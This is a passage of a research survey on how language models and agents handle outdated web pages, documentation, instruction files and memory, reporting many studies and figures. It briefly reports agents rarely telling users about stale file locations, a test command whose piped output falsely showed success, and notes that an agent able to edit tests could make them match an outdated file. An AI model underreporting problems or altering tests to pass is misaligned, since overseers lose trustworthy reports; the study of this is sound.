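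A system that searched only the versions in force on the date in the question did better. With its two search methods, GPT-5.2 reached the right outcome for 73% of the questions and Claude for 79–81%. A program read the date and removed the other versions beforehand, much as the version-aware stores in the previous section do, so the models didn't have to judge which version applied.

With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on cases whose facts predated late October 2014 than on newer ones. The other settings showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for a recency bias mixed. The models may have preferred newer versions of the statutes, or the search may not have found the old ones. Germany has no official machine-readable collection of past statutes, so the researchers had to use a privately run website.

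Web search didn't guarantee that models found recent changes either. On 115 questions about laws amended after the models' training, GPT-5.1 with web search fully met the standard for applying the right version in 17% of its answers. With the date filter, it did so in 73–75%. Searching was optional, so the model may not have searched for every question.

Guan and colleagues found a similar limit in medicine. They asked models what a guideline from a particular past year had recommended, and GPT-5 answered 38% of these questions correctly on its own. It reached 52% with one set of search tools and 44% with another. GPT-4.1 gained only two to four points. In one failed case, the model retrieved the right guideline, but a web search added documents that disagreed with it.

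### Ranking by date before the model reads

An operator can also use dates to decide which documents reach the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four closest documents and scores each one:

score = 0.5 · cos(q, d) + 0.5 · r + 0.1 · s

Here r is the document's year, scaled so that the oldest year in the collection is 0 and the newest is 1. The value of s is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another, and 0 if it doesn't.

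Suppose a shop's documents run from 2016 to 2026. Its 30-day refund page is from 2024 and its 60-day page is from 2026, and both have a similarity of 0.80 to the question. The old page scores 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. The new one scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, or 1.00 if it includes a notice that it replaces the old policy. Unlike the half-life rule, this rule keeps the newer page ahead as both pages age, although the lead shrinks as the collection spans more years. If both pages came from the same year, r would be the same for both. If somebody copied the old page to a new website in 2026 and its date changed, it would also score 0.90.

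For each question, the collection contained one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 7B and GPT-4o in both medicine and law, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. But 53% to 61% of the answers were still wrong. These rates appear to include questions that the models couldn't answer unaided, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier poisoning rates.

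Without dates, the changes ranged from a 4-point improvement to a decline of about 1 point, and none was statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, which made it worse than ordinary similarity search. The researchers didn't measure how many wrong answers this caused.

Favoring recent documents can also push current ones out of the results. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, the first five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Giving more weight to recent documents lowered these figures to 50% and 70%. Some of the lost documents were probably correct pages that nobody had needed to edit lately. Two other time-aware retrieval methods removed even more outdated passages, but also many more current ones.

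### A test with agents that can search again

None of these experiments settles what a current frontier agent would do with an old page. Ahmed and colleagues varied the date but didn't let the models look for a replacement, and they measured the applicability gap only on open models from 2024. Prior and colleagues let newer models search but couldn't control what the searches returned.

A better test would combine the two methods. An agent would receive a task with a stated date, either before or after the rule on an old page ended. Its first search would always return that page, and it could then search again in a fixed collection that contained the replacement page in only some runs. Depending on the run, the old page would show no date, its true publication date, its end date or a misleadingly recent "last updated" date.

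The tasks would need to include both well-known reversals and invented company policies, which no model could have learned in training. They should also include cases where the newest page is wrong for the task, such as a refund request made in June 2026, after the shop has announced the 60-day period but before it takes effect.

If the gap was near 1 on the invented policies whenever the agent could find the replacement page, that would show the agent can tell by searching whether a policy still applies. If the gap collapsed when the old page had a false "last updated" date, the agent would be relying on that date. If the gap was large for well-known reversals but small for invented policies, the agent would be relying on what it learned in training. Without the replacement page, the agent could not know that an invented policy had changed, so its best response would be to say that it couldn't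 confirm the old page.

The test needs a fixed collection because commercial search services don't always fetch the latest version of a page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) compared ordinary requests for 90 public pages with requests designed to force a new download. Anthropic's service gave a correct answer for 20 pages only with the forced download, and for 3 pages only with the ordinary request. The differences for OpenAI, Google and xAI were not statistically significant. An agent on the open web could therefore decide correctly to check a page again and still receive the old text.

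The researchers should also limit the number of searches, since agents in real use can't check everything. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) sets such a limit for agents that inherit notes from earlier work, and scores their decisions against the current record. With the same limit, the researchers could see whether an agent uses its searches on the pages most likely to have expired.

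## Does a credible source outweigh a repeated claim?

When dates don't show which document is current, a model can still consider who published each one and how many agree. Suppose a shop's returns page gives a limit of 60 days, while a customer forum and two coupon blogs still give 30. The returns page is the better source, but the old figure appears three times in the search results. Outdated claims may often be repeated more than current ones, since people have had longer to copy them.

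### How much a source's name changes the answer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured the effects of source credibility and repetition using invented facts, so that models couldn't rely on their training. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, each described in a small table, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. They also invented the sources: government agencies ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers, people with common names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

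The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each model saw two conflicting tables and had to answer a question about them with A or B. Many models tend to choose the first or the second option whatever it contains, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They then calculated a source preference score:

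SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives answer A, rescaled so that P(A) and P(B) add up to 1. Suppose a model gives each of two possible birth dates a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. When the first table comes from a civil registry and the second from a social media user, the probability of the first date rises to 0.62. The score is +0.12, or 12 percentage points in favor of the registry.

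Subtracting the probability for A without sources removes the effect of any other reason the model had for choosing A. However, the score doesn't show how often the model chooses A. A model whose probability for A rises from 0.30 to 0.42 also scores 12 points, but it still chooses B.

All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 favored institutions (government agencies and newspapers) over individuals (private people and social media users). The combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second.

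All the models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. When the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article number, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just choosing the larger number. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

This ranking doesn't help a model tell whether a statement still holds. If a forum user reports that a rule changed yesterday, the ranking favors the old official page.

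Schuster and colleagues had reason to isolate the source's name, because earlier work had mostly studied other influences. They describe *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), for example, as examining the relevance and style of evidence but not who it came from.

### Declining to choose

With two equally plausible tables and no sources, a model has no good reason to choose either. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Without sources, eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and the three OLMo models gave it 1% or less. Only the Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave it more than 50%, at 59%.

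Larger models were usually more likely to abstain than smaller ones from the same family. Adding sources had no consistent effect. It lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's probability of abstaining from 59% to 46% but raised the 14-billion-parameter model's from 46% to 56%. Even with the option to abstain, 11 of the 13 models ranked the four kinds of source as they had before.

These low rates are a problem for anyone who wants models to report disagreements. Most of these models tend to guess between two contradictory tables instead of choosing the option that the question has no answer. They might do better writing full answers, where they could give both dates and name the source of each.

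### What models state and what they choose

An operator might try to learn which sources a model prefers by asking it. Schuster and colleagues asked models questions such as "Who would you consider a more credible informant?", followed by the names of two sources but no conflicting facts. They tried 15 comparisons on each of the 13 models, 195 in all.

In 139 cases, the model's stated preference agreed with its choices between tables but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, the stated preference contradicted those choices. For instance, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favored information from younger people over information from older people when answering factual questions, but named the older person when asked which of the two was more credible.

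The ranking a model gives when asked which sources it trusts therefore poorly predicts which documents it will follow. The order may be right and the ranking may still greatly overstate how much that order affects the model's answers.

### Copies and independent agreement

Two sources that agree are better evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a government agency is right 80% of the time, each social media user is right 70% of the time, and a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. If one user contradicts the agency, the probability that the user is right is:

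0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

If two users contradict the agency and their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is:

0.2 × 0.7² / (0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.3²) = 0.58

The model should now side with the users. But if the second user only copied the first, the probability stays at 0.37 and the model should side with the agency.

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction. In each test, a single table from a government agency gave one answer, and a table from social media users gave the other. They separately varied the number of users and the number of copies of the users' table, and measured how much the source preference score changed from its value with one table on each side.

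| How the users' claim appears | Users | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.90 points |
| One table that names both users | 2 | 1 | 6.17 points |
| Two tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.04 points |

Printing the table a second time shifted the models about as much when it came from the same user (third row) as when it came from a new one (first row), and in both cases all 13 models ended up favoring social media over the government. When the second user appeared only as an extra name above a single table (second row), the models kept favoring the government. These results don't fit the idea that models count sources, which would make the first two rows about the same and the third near zero.

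The 6-point shift may understate the effect of a second source. An extra name in a heading is only a few tokens long, and a model may attend to it less than to a second person's account of the facts in their own words. The 30-point shift is harder to explain away, because the second copy contained no new information.

Most models also favored a table with no source over a table from a named source when the researchers printed the unsourced table twice. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, so a good source does reduce the effect somewhat, but usually not enough to outweigh it.

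Jin and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that a model leaned towards whichever answer more passages supported. They gave LLaMA 2 7B, a model from 2023, between 5 and 20 passages and varied the balance of true and misleading ones from two against none to none against two. Each added passage brought both more text and, apparently, another source, so their test couldn't separate the effects of the two. The results from *Whose Facts Win?* suggest that this "majority rule" may have been largely an effect of repeated text.

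### Paraphrased copies

Exact copies are easy to remove before a model reads them. But a shop's old refund rule usually remains in an FAQ, an email template and a blog post, each worded slightly differently. A search that finds one will tend to find the others.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested how paraphrased passages affect models' answers to contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The full collection has 1,635 questions and 15,058 web passages. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that all opposed the answer it had given without documents. The passages came from different web pages in one condition and were rewordings of a single page in the other. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

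| Model | Different pages | Rewordings of one page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 68% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 64% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67% | 74% |

Llama followed different pages more often than rewordings when it had only one or two passages, but the reverse was true when it had more. Among the answers that changed, all four models needed fewer different pages than rewordings. Llama needed an average of 1.3 different pages, compared with 1.7 rewordings.

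The experiment's design may explain some of the gap in the table. The collection averages fewer than five passages per side of each question, so there may often have been too few different pages to reach ten passages, while a program can generate any number of rewordings. The two conditions would be easier to compare if both had stopped at the same number of passages for each question.

Rewordings had less of an advantage when the context already contained one passage for each side. Models then changed their answers less often, and different pages again influenced Llama more than rewordings did. In the smaller models, rewordings were still sometimes stronger. Placing the current refund page beside the old ones may therefore give some protection against copies, but a system that retrieves only the old page and its copies would not have that protection.

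Naphade removed web addresses and publication dates from all the passages, so the models could only have known that several came from one page by noticing how similar they were. The test is closer to a search engine that returns only text than to one that shows where each result came from.

Asking the model which passage mattered doesn't solve the problem. Naphade had Llama name the passage whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each passage in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among about nine passages per question.

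### Training a model to discount copies

A simple instruction helps a little. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition in every model family, but only the largest Llama model returned to the order of preference it had shown without repetition.

They then tried retraining Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and adjusted a second copy, the student, to give the same probabilities as the teacher even when a table appeared twice. The student's training minimized this loss:

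L = 0.2 · D[T(single), S(single)] + 0.8 · D[T(single), S(repeated)]

T is the teacher and S is the student. "Single" means that each table appears once, and "repeated" means that one of them appears twice. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p from the teacher, and q and 1 − q from the student, it is:

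D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.62 when each table appears once. Before training, the student gives the same probability, so the first term is 0. When the opposing table appears twice, the student's probability for the government's answer falls to 0.35. D is then 0.15, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the effect of the second copy, while the first term penalizes changes to its answers where nothing is repeated.

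The researchers trained on 1,500 examples with newspapers and private people as sources. They then tested on different entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. They combined the retraining with an instruction to consider credibility. The figures are averages over seven training runs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points |
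| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

After training, repeating a claim had almost four-fifths less effect on the model, and the model kept most of its preference for named sources. This held for kinds of source it had not seen in training, which suggests it learned something more general than a rule about newspapers. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card.

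It is unclear whether this would work in a real system. The copies were identical tables, and Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their setting. They didn't test whether the trained model also discounts paraphrases. The training also keeps the model's existing source preferences. If the model favors an expired government page, it will favor that page more firmly after training, even when several users have repeated the correct new rule.

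All the main results come from multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning first. The facts were in English, the tables gave the models no writing style to judge, and the two answers were equally plausible. None of the models was a frontier model even when the study appeared.

### Labels that show who wrote a document

A document's label can also affect which sources a model cites, even when the text is the same. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Abolghasemi (2026) gave models questions with ten documents each, only one of which contained the answer, and asked for an answer with citations. Each document was labeled as written by a human or a language model.

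In the most informative version of the test, humans wrote all ten documents and only the labels changed. The table gives the results for real search queries. Citation precision is the share of a model's citations that point to the document with the answer.

| Model and measure | Answer document labeled human, others AI | Answer document labeled AI, others human |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, citation precision | 57% | 46% |
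| Llama 3 8B, correct answers | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-4, citation precision | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-4, correct answers | 78% | 79% |

The labels changed the citations more than the answers. A model could therefore take its answer from a document labeled "AI" and cite a different one. A reader who followed the citation would then check the wrong page, and might not discover that the actual source had expired.

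These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the direction of the effect may differ in others. When Schuster and colleagues attributed one table to "User" and the other to "AI Assistant", smaller models mostly favored the assistant and larger ones the user, except for the Gemma models, which always favored the user. The two experiments differ somewhat, since a user in a conversation also gives the model its task.

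### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy), tested models on much more obvious differences in source quality. The documents covered fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and each was written in the style of a particular source and labeled with that source's web address. The sources ranged from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling texts of unknown origin. The prompts included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy documents.

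In the first task, the only relevant document came from 4chan, the fan fiction site or an unknown author, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know the answer. In the second, a good source and a poor one gave slightly different figures. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from one good source and one poor one, and the summary counted as an error if it included a fact found only in the poor source. The table gives error rates averaged over the sources.

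| Model | Poor source only | Good and poor source disagree | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | over 99% | 20% | 41% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 4% | 42% |
| o3 | over 99% | 5% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 9% | 23% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They did much better than GPT-4o when two sources disagreed. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models did better on all three tasks, but their figures support this less clearly for summaries, where o3 made more errors than GPT-4o. When given only a poor source, o3 was also no better than GPT-4o.

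Larger models weren't reliably better. On the task with two conflicting sources, Gemma 3 27B clearly beat Gemma 3 4B only when the poor source was of unknown origin, and Llama 3 70B did slightly worse than Llama 3 8B. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have improved.

Every model could name the more reliable source when asked, so the errors didn't come from not knowing which sources are reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a Reuters article and an article from an unreliable site that disagreed about the color of Colin Powell's shirt. It replied that it didn't know the answer, but when asked to explain, it added that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. In another case, it noted in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, but still included a named grant program from the fan fiction in its summary.

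These results are consistent with the gap that Schuster and colleagues found between stated and actual preferences. They also suggest that the gap is widest when acting on the stated preference would leave the model without an answer. An agent whose search returns only an outdated page may likewise recognize that the page is outdated and use it anyway.

The poor sources were also recognizable by their style. When Ahdritz and Kleiman instead used pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 20% to 29% and Gemini's from 9% to 24%. The sources were probably harder to tell apart because their writing styles were more similar. An expired policy and its replacement usually come from the same publisher and look almost the same, so models can't use style or reputation to distinguish them. Ahdritz and Kleiman expect outdated information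 to be harder for models to discard than untrustworthy information.

### Whether reasoning models count copies as witnesses

The SMeL Test never repeated a claim, and the tests with repeated tables allowed no reasoning. Naphade asked models to reason step by step, which shifted their probabilities by less than half a point on average. But the models had already answered by then, so their reasoning may only have justified those answers. Settling the question would require a test in which models reason before they answer.

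Such a test could give one model the three arrangements of tables from *Whose Facts Win?*, first with reasoning switched on and then with it off. The model would write its own answers and could decline to answer. The test would also need two new conditions with the same number of words. In one, two users would report separate evidence, such as a receipt from last week and an email from the shop. In the other, the same users would describe the same old forum post, each in their own words.

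A model that counts independent sources should shift its answers towards the users' claim in the first new condition but hardly at all in the second, where both reports have the same origin. It should also ignore a single user's repeated table. If reasoning removed only the effect of identical tables, the model would be recognizing duplicate text without tracing where the claims came from. The researchers should score the answers rather than the reasoning, because a model can note that two reports share an origin and still follow them.

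### What deployed assistants cite

How much these preferences matter in practice depends on which pages assistants find and use. For *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions about shopping, facts, debates and other matters to eight language models with web search, to Google Search, and to three search tools made for AI systems. They collected 3,996 web pages. For the language models, they counted only pages cited in the final answer.

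A Qwen model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three were about the content (relevance, accuracy and neutrality), and these had more weight in the overall score. The other five were freshness, the accountability of the author, the accountability of the owner, the website's reputation and the clarity of the layout.

GPT-5 had the best overall score and came first on six of the eight measures, including all three for accountability and reputation. Grok 4.1 Fast was second. The search tool Gensee came third because its pages were very relevant, although they scored lower for authority. One of the researchers works for Gensee's maker. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the search tool Tavily had the lowest scores. Perplexity's pages averaged 3.62 for neutrality, compared with 4.55 for GPT-5's.

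The choice of search tool may matter as much as the model's reasoning. Jin, Liu and colleagues report that a non-reasoning DeepSeek model with a high-quality search tool outperformed a DeepSeek reasoning model with a poorer one. They also found that the best systems cited pages that differed considerably from Google's top results.

The freshness scores are the least reliable of the eight. To check the scoring model, two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand. The model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.91 points for freshness and 0.37 to 0.56 for the other measures. Its errors on new pages could be larger, because the researchers took the examples in its instructions from the same 45 pages.

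The freshness measure also mixes how recently a page was updated with whether its content is still accurate. A page gets the top score if it was updated recently or if it fits the period the question is about, and the lowest score if its age has made it wrong or misleading.

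## Does running the code expose outdated documentation?

A coding agent can run a command from a manual to see whether it still works, which isn't possible with something like a returns policy. Software already seemed to be one of the safer fields. Even without running anything, the open models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests had poisoning rates of only 17–35% for software. How much running the code helps depends on how the documentation went out of date.

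### Which changes raise an error

A library is a package of ready-made functions that other programs use. Its documentation can go stale in at least four ways.

| Change | Example | What happens when old code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Python 3.12 dropped distutils, a package of tools for distributing code | The program stops with an error |
| Renamed or moved | SciPy moved comb, which counts combinations, from scipy.misc to scipy.special | The program stops with an error once the old name is gone |
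| Deprecated but still working | PyTorch 1.9 deprecated torch.lstsq in favor of torch.linalg.lstsq | The program gets its result, at most with a warning |
| Same name, new default | scikit-learn 0.22 changed the default of a setting called gamma from "auto" to "scale" | The program gets a different result, with no error |

Code that uses deprecated functions can still run, so a successful run doesn't prove that the code is current. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of library versions, therefore counts a function as deprecated once it no longer appears in the documentation, even if it still runs.

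The changed default is the most dangerous of the four. Gamma controls how quickly the similarity between two data points falls with the distance d between them:

similarity = exp(−gamma · d²)

The "auto" setting makes gamma 1 divided by the number of features, and "scale" also divides by the variance of the data. With 10 features and a variance of 25, gamma is 0.1 under "auto" and 0.004 under "scale". If the squared distance between two points is 50, this change raises their similarity from 0.007 to 0.82. A tutorial written for the old default therefore describes a very different model from the one its code now produces. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes a case in which accuracy changed by 77 percentage points between versions without an error or a failed test.

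A good test can still expose a silent change. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chatbot plugin for coffee-shop polls that used the lodash library to pick three random items. Version 3.10.1 returned three, but version 4.17.21 ignored the number and returned one. The call raised no error, but the plugin ended up with an empty list of venues, and six of its tests failed.

### What models gain from running their code

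Early research measured how often models wrote outdated calls when they couldn't run code. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 28,125 Python functions that used either a deprecated library function or its replacement. They cut each one off just before that call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5, write the next line. Among the completions that used either function, about 25–37% used the deprecated one. The share was 70–90% when the original code had used the deprecated function and 9–18% when it had used the replacement. The surrounding code therefore acted much like a stale document. Running the completions would have exposed only some of these cases, because many deprecated functions still work.

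In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) ran the models' code. They wrote 328 problems about 26 Python libraries, each specifying the library version to use, and scored the answers with hidden tests. When a model's first attempt failed, they could also show it the error from a separate, visible test and let it try again.

| Model and attempt | Passed visible test | Passed hidden tests |
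|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, first attempt | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1, after feedback | 76.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first attempt | 55.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after feedback | 75.9% | 65.9% |

Feedback raised GPT-4.1's hidden-test score by about 15 points, compared with 10 points for retrieving documentation instead. But its score on the visible test rose by almost 28 points, which means many of its corrections passed that test without solving the whole problem. Developers also seldom have an existing test for the change that the documentation missed.

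Misra and colleagues then tested web-searching agents with and without a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The sandbox had the right library versions installed. It raised scores in eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 42% to 55% with one search tool, and GPT-4o's from 25% to 50% with another. In the ninth combination, Gemini 1.5 Pro with Perplexity, the score fell from 46.5% to 44.4%, a difference small enough to be noise.

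Models did best on functions that had kept their names but changed their behavior, passing about 55–65% of these problems on the first attempt. Such silent changes therefore aren't necessarily harder to code for when the request names the version and the tests target the change. They are hard to notice when the request doesn't name the version and the tests don't target the change.

None of these problems included a deliberately outdated page. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this, with 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. Retrieving the documentation raised the share of correct answers by 83–220%, depending on the library. The models couldn't run their code, and the researchers ran it only to grade it.

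They also put errors into the documentation, such as adding "func_" to the start of every function's name. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate fell by 37% when the wrong name was in the example code and by 3% when it was in the prose. For the larger of two Qwen models, the drops were only 5% and 3%. Wrong names in examples hardly affected GPT-4o-mini on Pandas, a very popular library that it probably knew well from training. Execution corrects this kind of mistake most easily, because no function with the wrong name exists and a single run would have exposed any answer that copied it.

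### When wrong code runs cleanly

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when code runs but gives wrong results. They built 73 tasks around documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. Each task involved repairing an old program so that it produced the same results on the new version. Repairs were combinations of prewritten code fragments, so the researchers could check every possible repair.

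Tests on typical inputs missed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input chosen to trigger the change described in the release notes cut this to 6.5%.

One change they mention shows how much the choice of test input matters. Python 3.12 made sum() more accurate for decimal numbers, so totals may no longer match those in stored accounts. Adding 0.1 ten times used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0, but adding 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.75 in both versions. A test that added only 0.5 and 0.25 would miss the change, and a programmer with only the old documentation would have no particular reason to try adding 0.1 ten times.

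Models can write such inputs too. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost model that was given the release notes but not the hidden tests, wrote up to three per task, which cut the share to 7%. In a later round with harder wrong repairs, inputs from two weaker models did not pass the preregistered test.

Models also wrote whole programs. Among the wrong programs that ran cleanly on typical inputs, the extra input lowered the share that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b and from 65% to 11% for qwen3.6. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were harder to catch, and the share fell only from 71% to 48%. More capable models may therefore leave fewer errors, but ones harder to find by testing.

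Running the code was most useful here after someone had read a current document. It also depended on a copy of the old version, because the researchers ran the old program there to get the expected results.

### Instruction files in repositories

A repository holds a project's files, usually with the history of their changes. Many now include an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of every session. It typically explains how to test the project, where things are and which coding conventions to follow.

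It is unclear how much instruction files such as AGENTS.md help agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 repositories. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Files written by language models lowered it slightly and raised costs by over 20%. The agents followed the instructions. For example, they used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. An earlier experiment on 124 code changes found that agents finished faster with an instruction file.

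Developers often neglect to update these files. Treude and Baltes checked 356 repositories and found apparently stale references to code in 23% of them (cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, 2026). According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), a survey of 441 company repositories found that developers had never changed 74% of such files after adding them.

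Xu and Wu tested whether agents follow outdated conventions. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. They had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway.

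Tests seldom exposed the outdated file, because code that prints messages works as well as code that logs them. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those. No tests failed in any other run. Xu and Wu restored the original tests before running them, which matters because an agent that can edit tests can make them agree with an outdated file.

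The agents may have followed the documentation file because they received it as an instruction, whereas they received the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, partly so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. When a sentence added to the user's instructions told the agents to follow existing code if it disagreed with documentation, they followed the code in 91% of their choices, and all the tests passed. But in these projects the code was always right. If a team adopts a new convention and updates the file first, the same sentence would make agents keep writing code in the old way.

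### A test command that ran no tests

Outdated commands and file locations should be easier to detect because they no longer work. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real examples that had survived 2 to 13 later edits of their files. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs in 732 runs, with the outdated line left in, corrected or removed.

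One line of the documentation gave a command for testing part of a Python project, but the tests had since moved to another folder. The agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. The test program found no tests and reported an error, but the agents had passed its output through a second command that displays only a few lines. The system reported success because it checked the status of that second command. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the repair ran no tests, though the printed message usually showed this.

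The agents generally recovered by searching for the right folder, and they fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, the same number as with the corrected line. Sonnet needed about two extra steps. Removing the outdated line instead of leaving it in did not save Sonnet any steps, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

The agents used an outdated folder for adding a component in 55 of 80 runs, but never used an outdated code location that their tasks didn't need. Across all three examples, they encountered an outdated location in 133 runs and recovered in 130. They told the user about it in only 21 and never corrected the file. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) likewise observed no cases of agents checking documentation against code. Running the code can therefore help an agent finish its task while the documentation stays wrong, so the next agent has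 to repeat the work.

### Where there is no safe trial

Tests catch errors only in the behavior they cover, and they can be based on outdated information too. Suppose a shop's refund program has a test checking that it rejects returns after 30 days. If the shop extends the limit to 60 days but nobody updates the test, the outdated program still passes and a correct one fails. Running the code can show that the program matches the test, but not that either matches the shop's policy.

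Advice about live systems can be even harder to test. An old page might explain the order in which to restart servers or which records are safe to delete. The deletion command could run without an error and still remove data that the company has since started using. The outdated wiki in Amazon's incident may have contained this kind of advice.

An agent can sometimes test a command on a copy of the system, on one server out of many, or with a dry run, which lists the planned changes without making them. But a copy may lack the real traffic that causes the failure, and a dry run doesn't show whether anyone needs the records a command would delete. When a mistake would be hard to undo, the agent needs current information from a maintained record or a person responsible for the system before it acts.

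### Separating reading from running

These studies don't show how many outdated calls agents avoid by reading and how many they correct only after an error. An experiment could separate the two by giving every agent an outdated page, giving some of them the release notes as well, and saving each agent's first draft before it runs anything. Half of each group could then run their code and revise it. The other half would revise without running it, to measure how many mistakes agents correct just by looking again.

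Suppose 60 of 100 first drafts are wrong when agents have only the old page, and 25 are wrong when they have the release notes. Reading the release notes then prevents 35 errors. If agents with only the old page reduce their 60 errors to 50 by revising alone and to 30 when they can also run the code, execution accounts for 20 of the 30 corrections.

The researchers should report these figures separately for changes that raise errors and changes that don't, and score the final programs with hidden tests aimed at each change. They could select tasks as *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) does, by discarding any task where the code a model writes without documentation passes under both the old and the new version. They should also prevent agents without the release notes from reading the installed library's code, or count that as reading. Finally, they should check that each test command actually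 ran some tests.

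## Do agents stop using a memory that has become outdated?

An agent often gets no warning that a note in its own memory is outdated, whereas a coding agent that follows an outdated manual may get an error message. Suppose an assistant has saved the name of a user's usual airline, and the user then switches to another. The assistant can still book the old airline without any error, and no publisher is responsible for updating the note.

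In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) separately measured how often a model acts on an outdated note and how much worse it performs than with no memory.

reliance = P(the action matches the outdated value)

net effect = accuracy with the memory − accuracy without it

One study tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 300 short scenarios with three possible actions each. In half of the scenarios, the Benefit suite, the model needed the stored fact, for example to book the user's usual airline. In the other half, the Safety suite, the prompt also supplied the current value. For example, a calendar entry might put a meeting in Room B while the stored note gave Room A.

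### Reliance and harm

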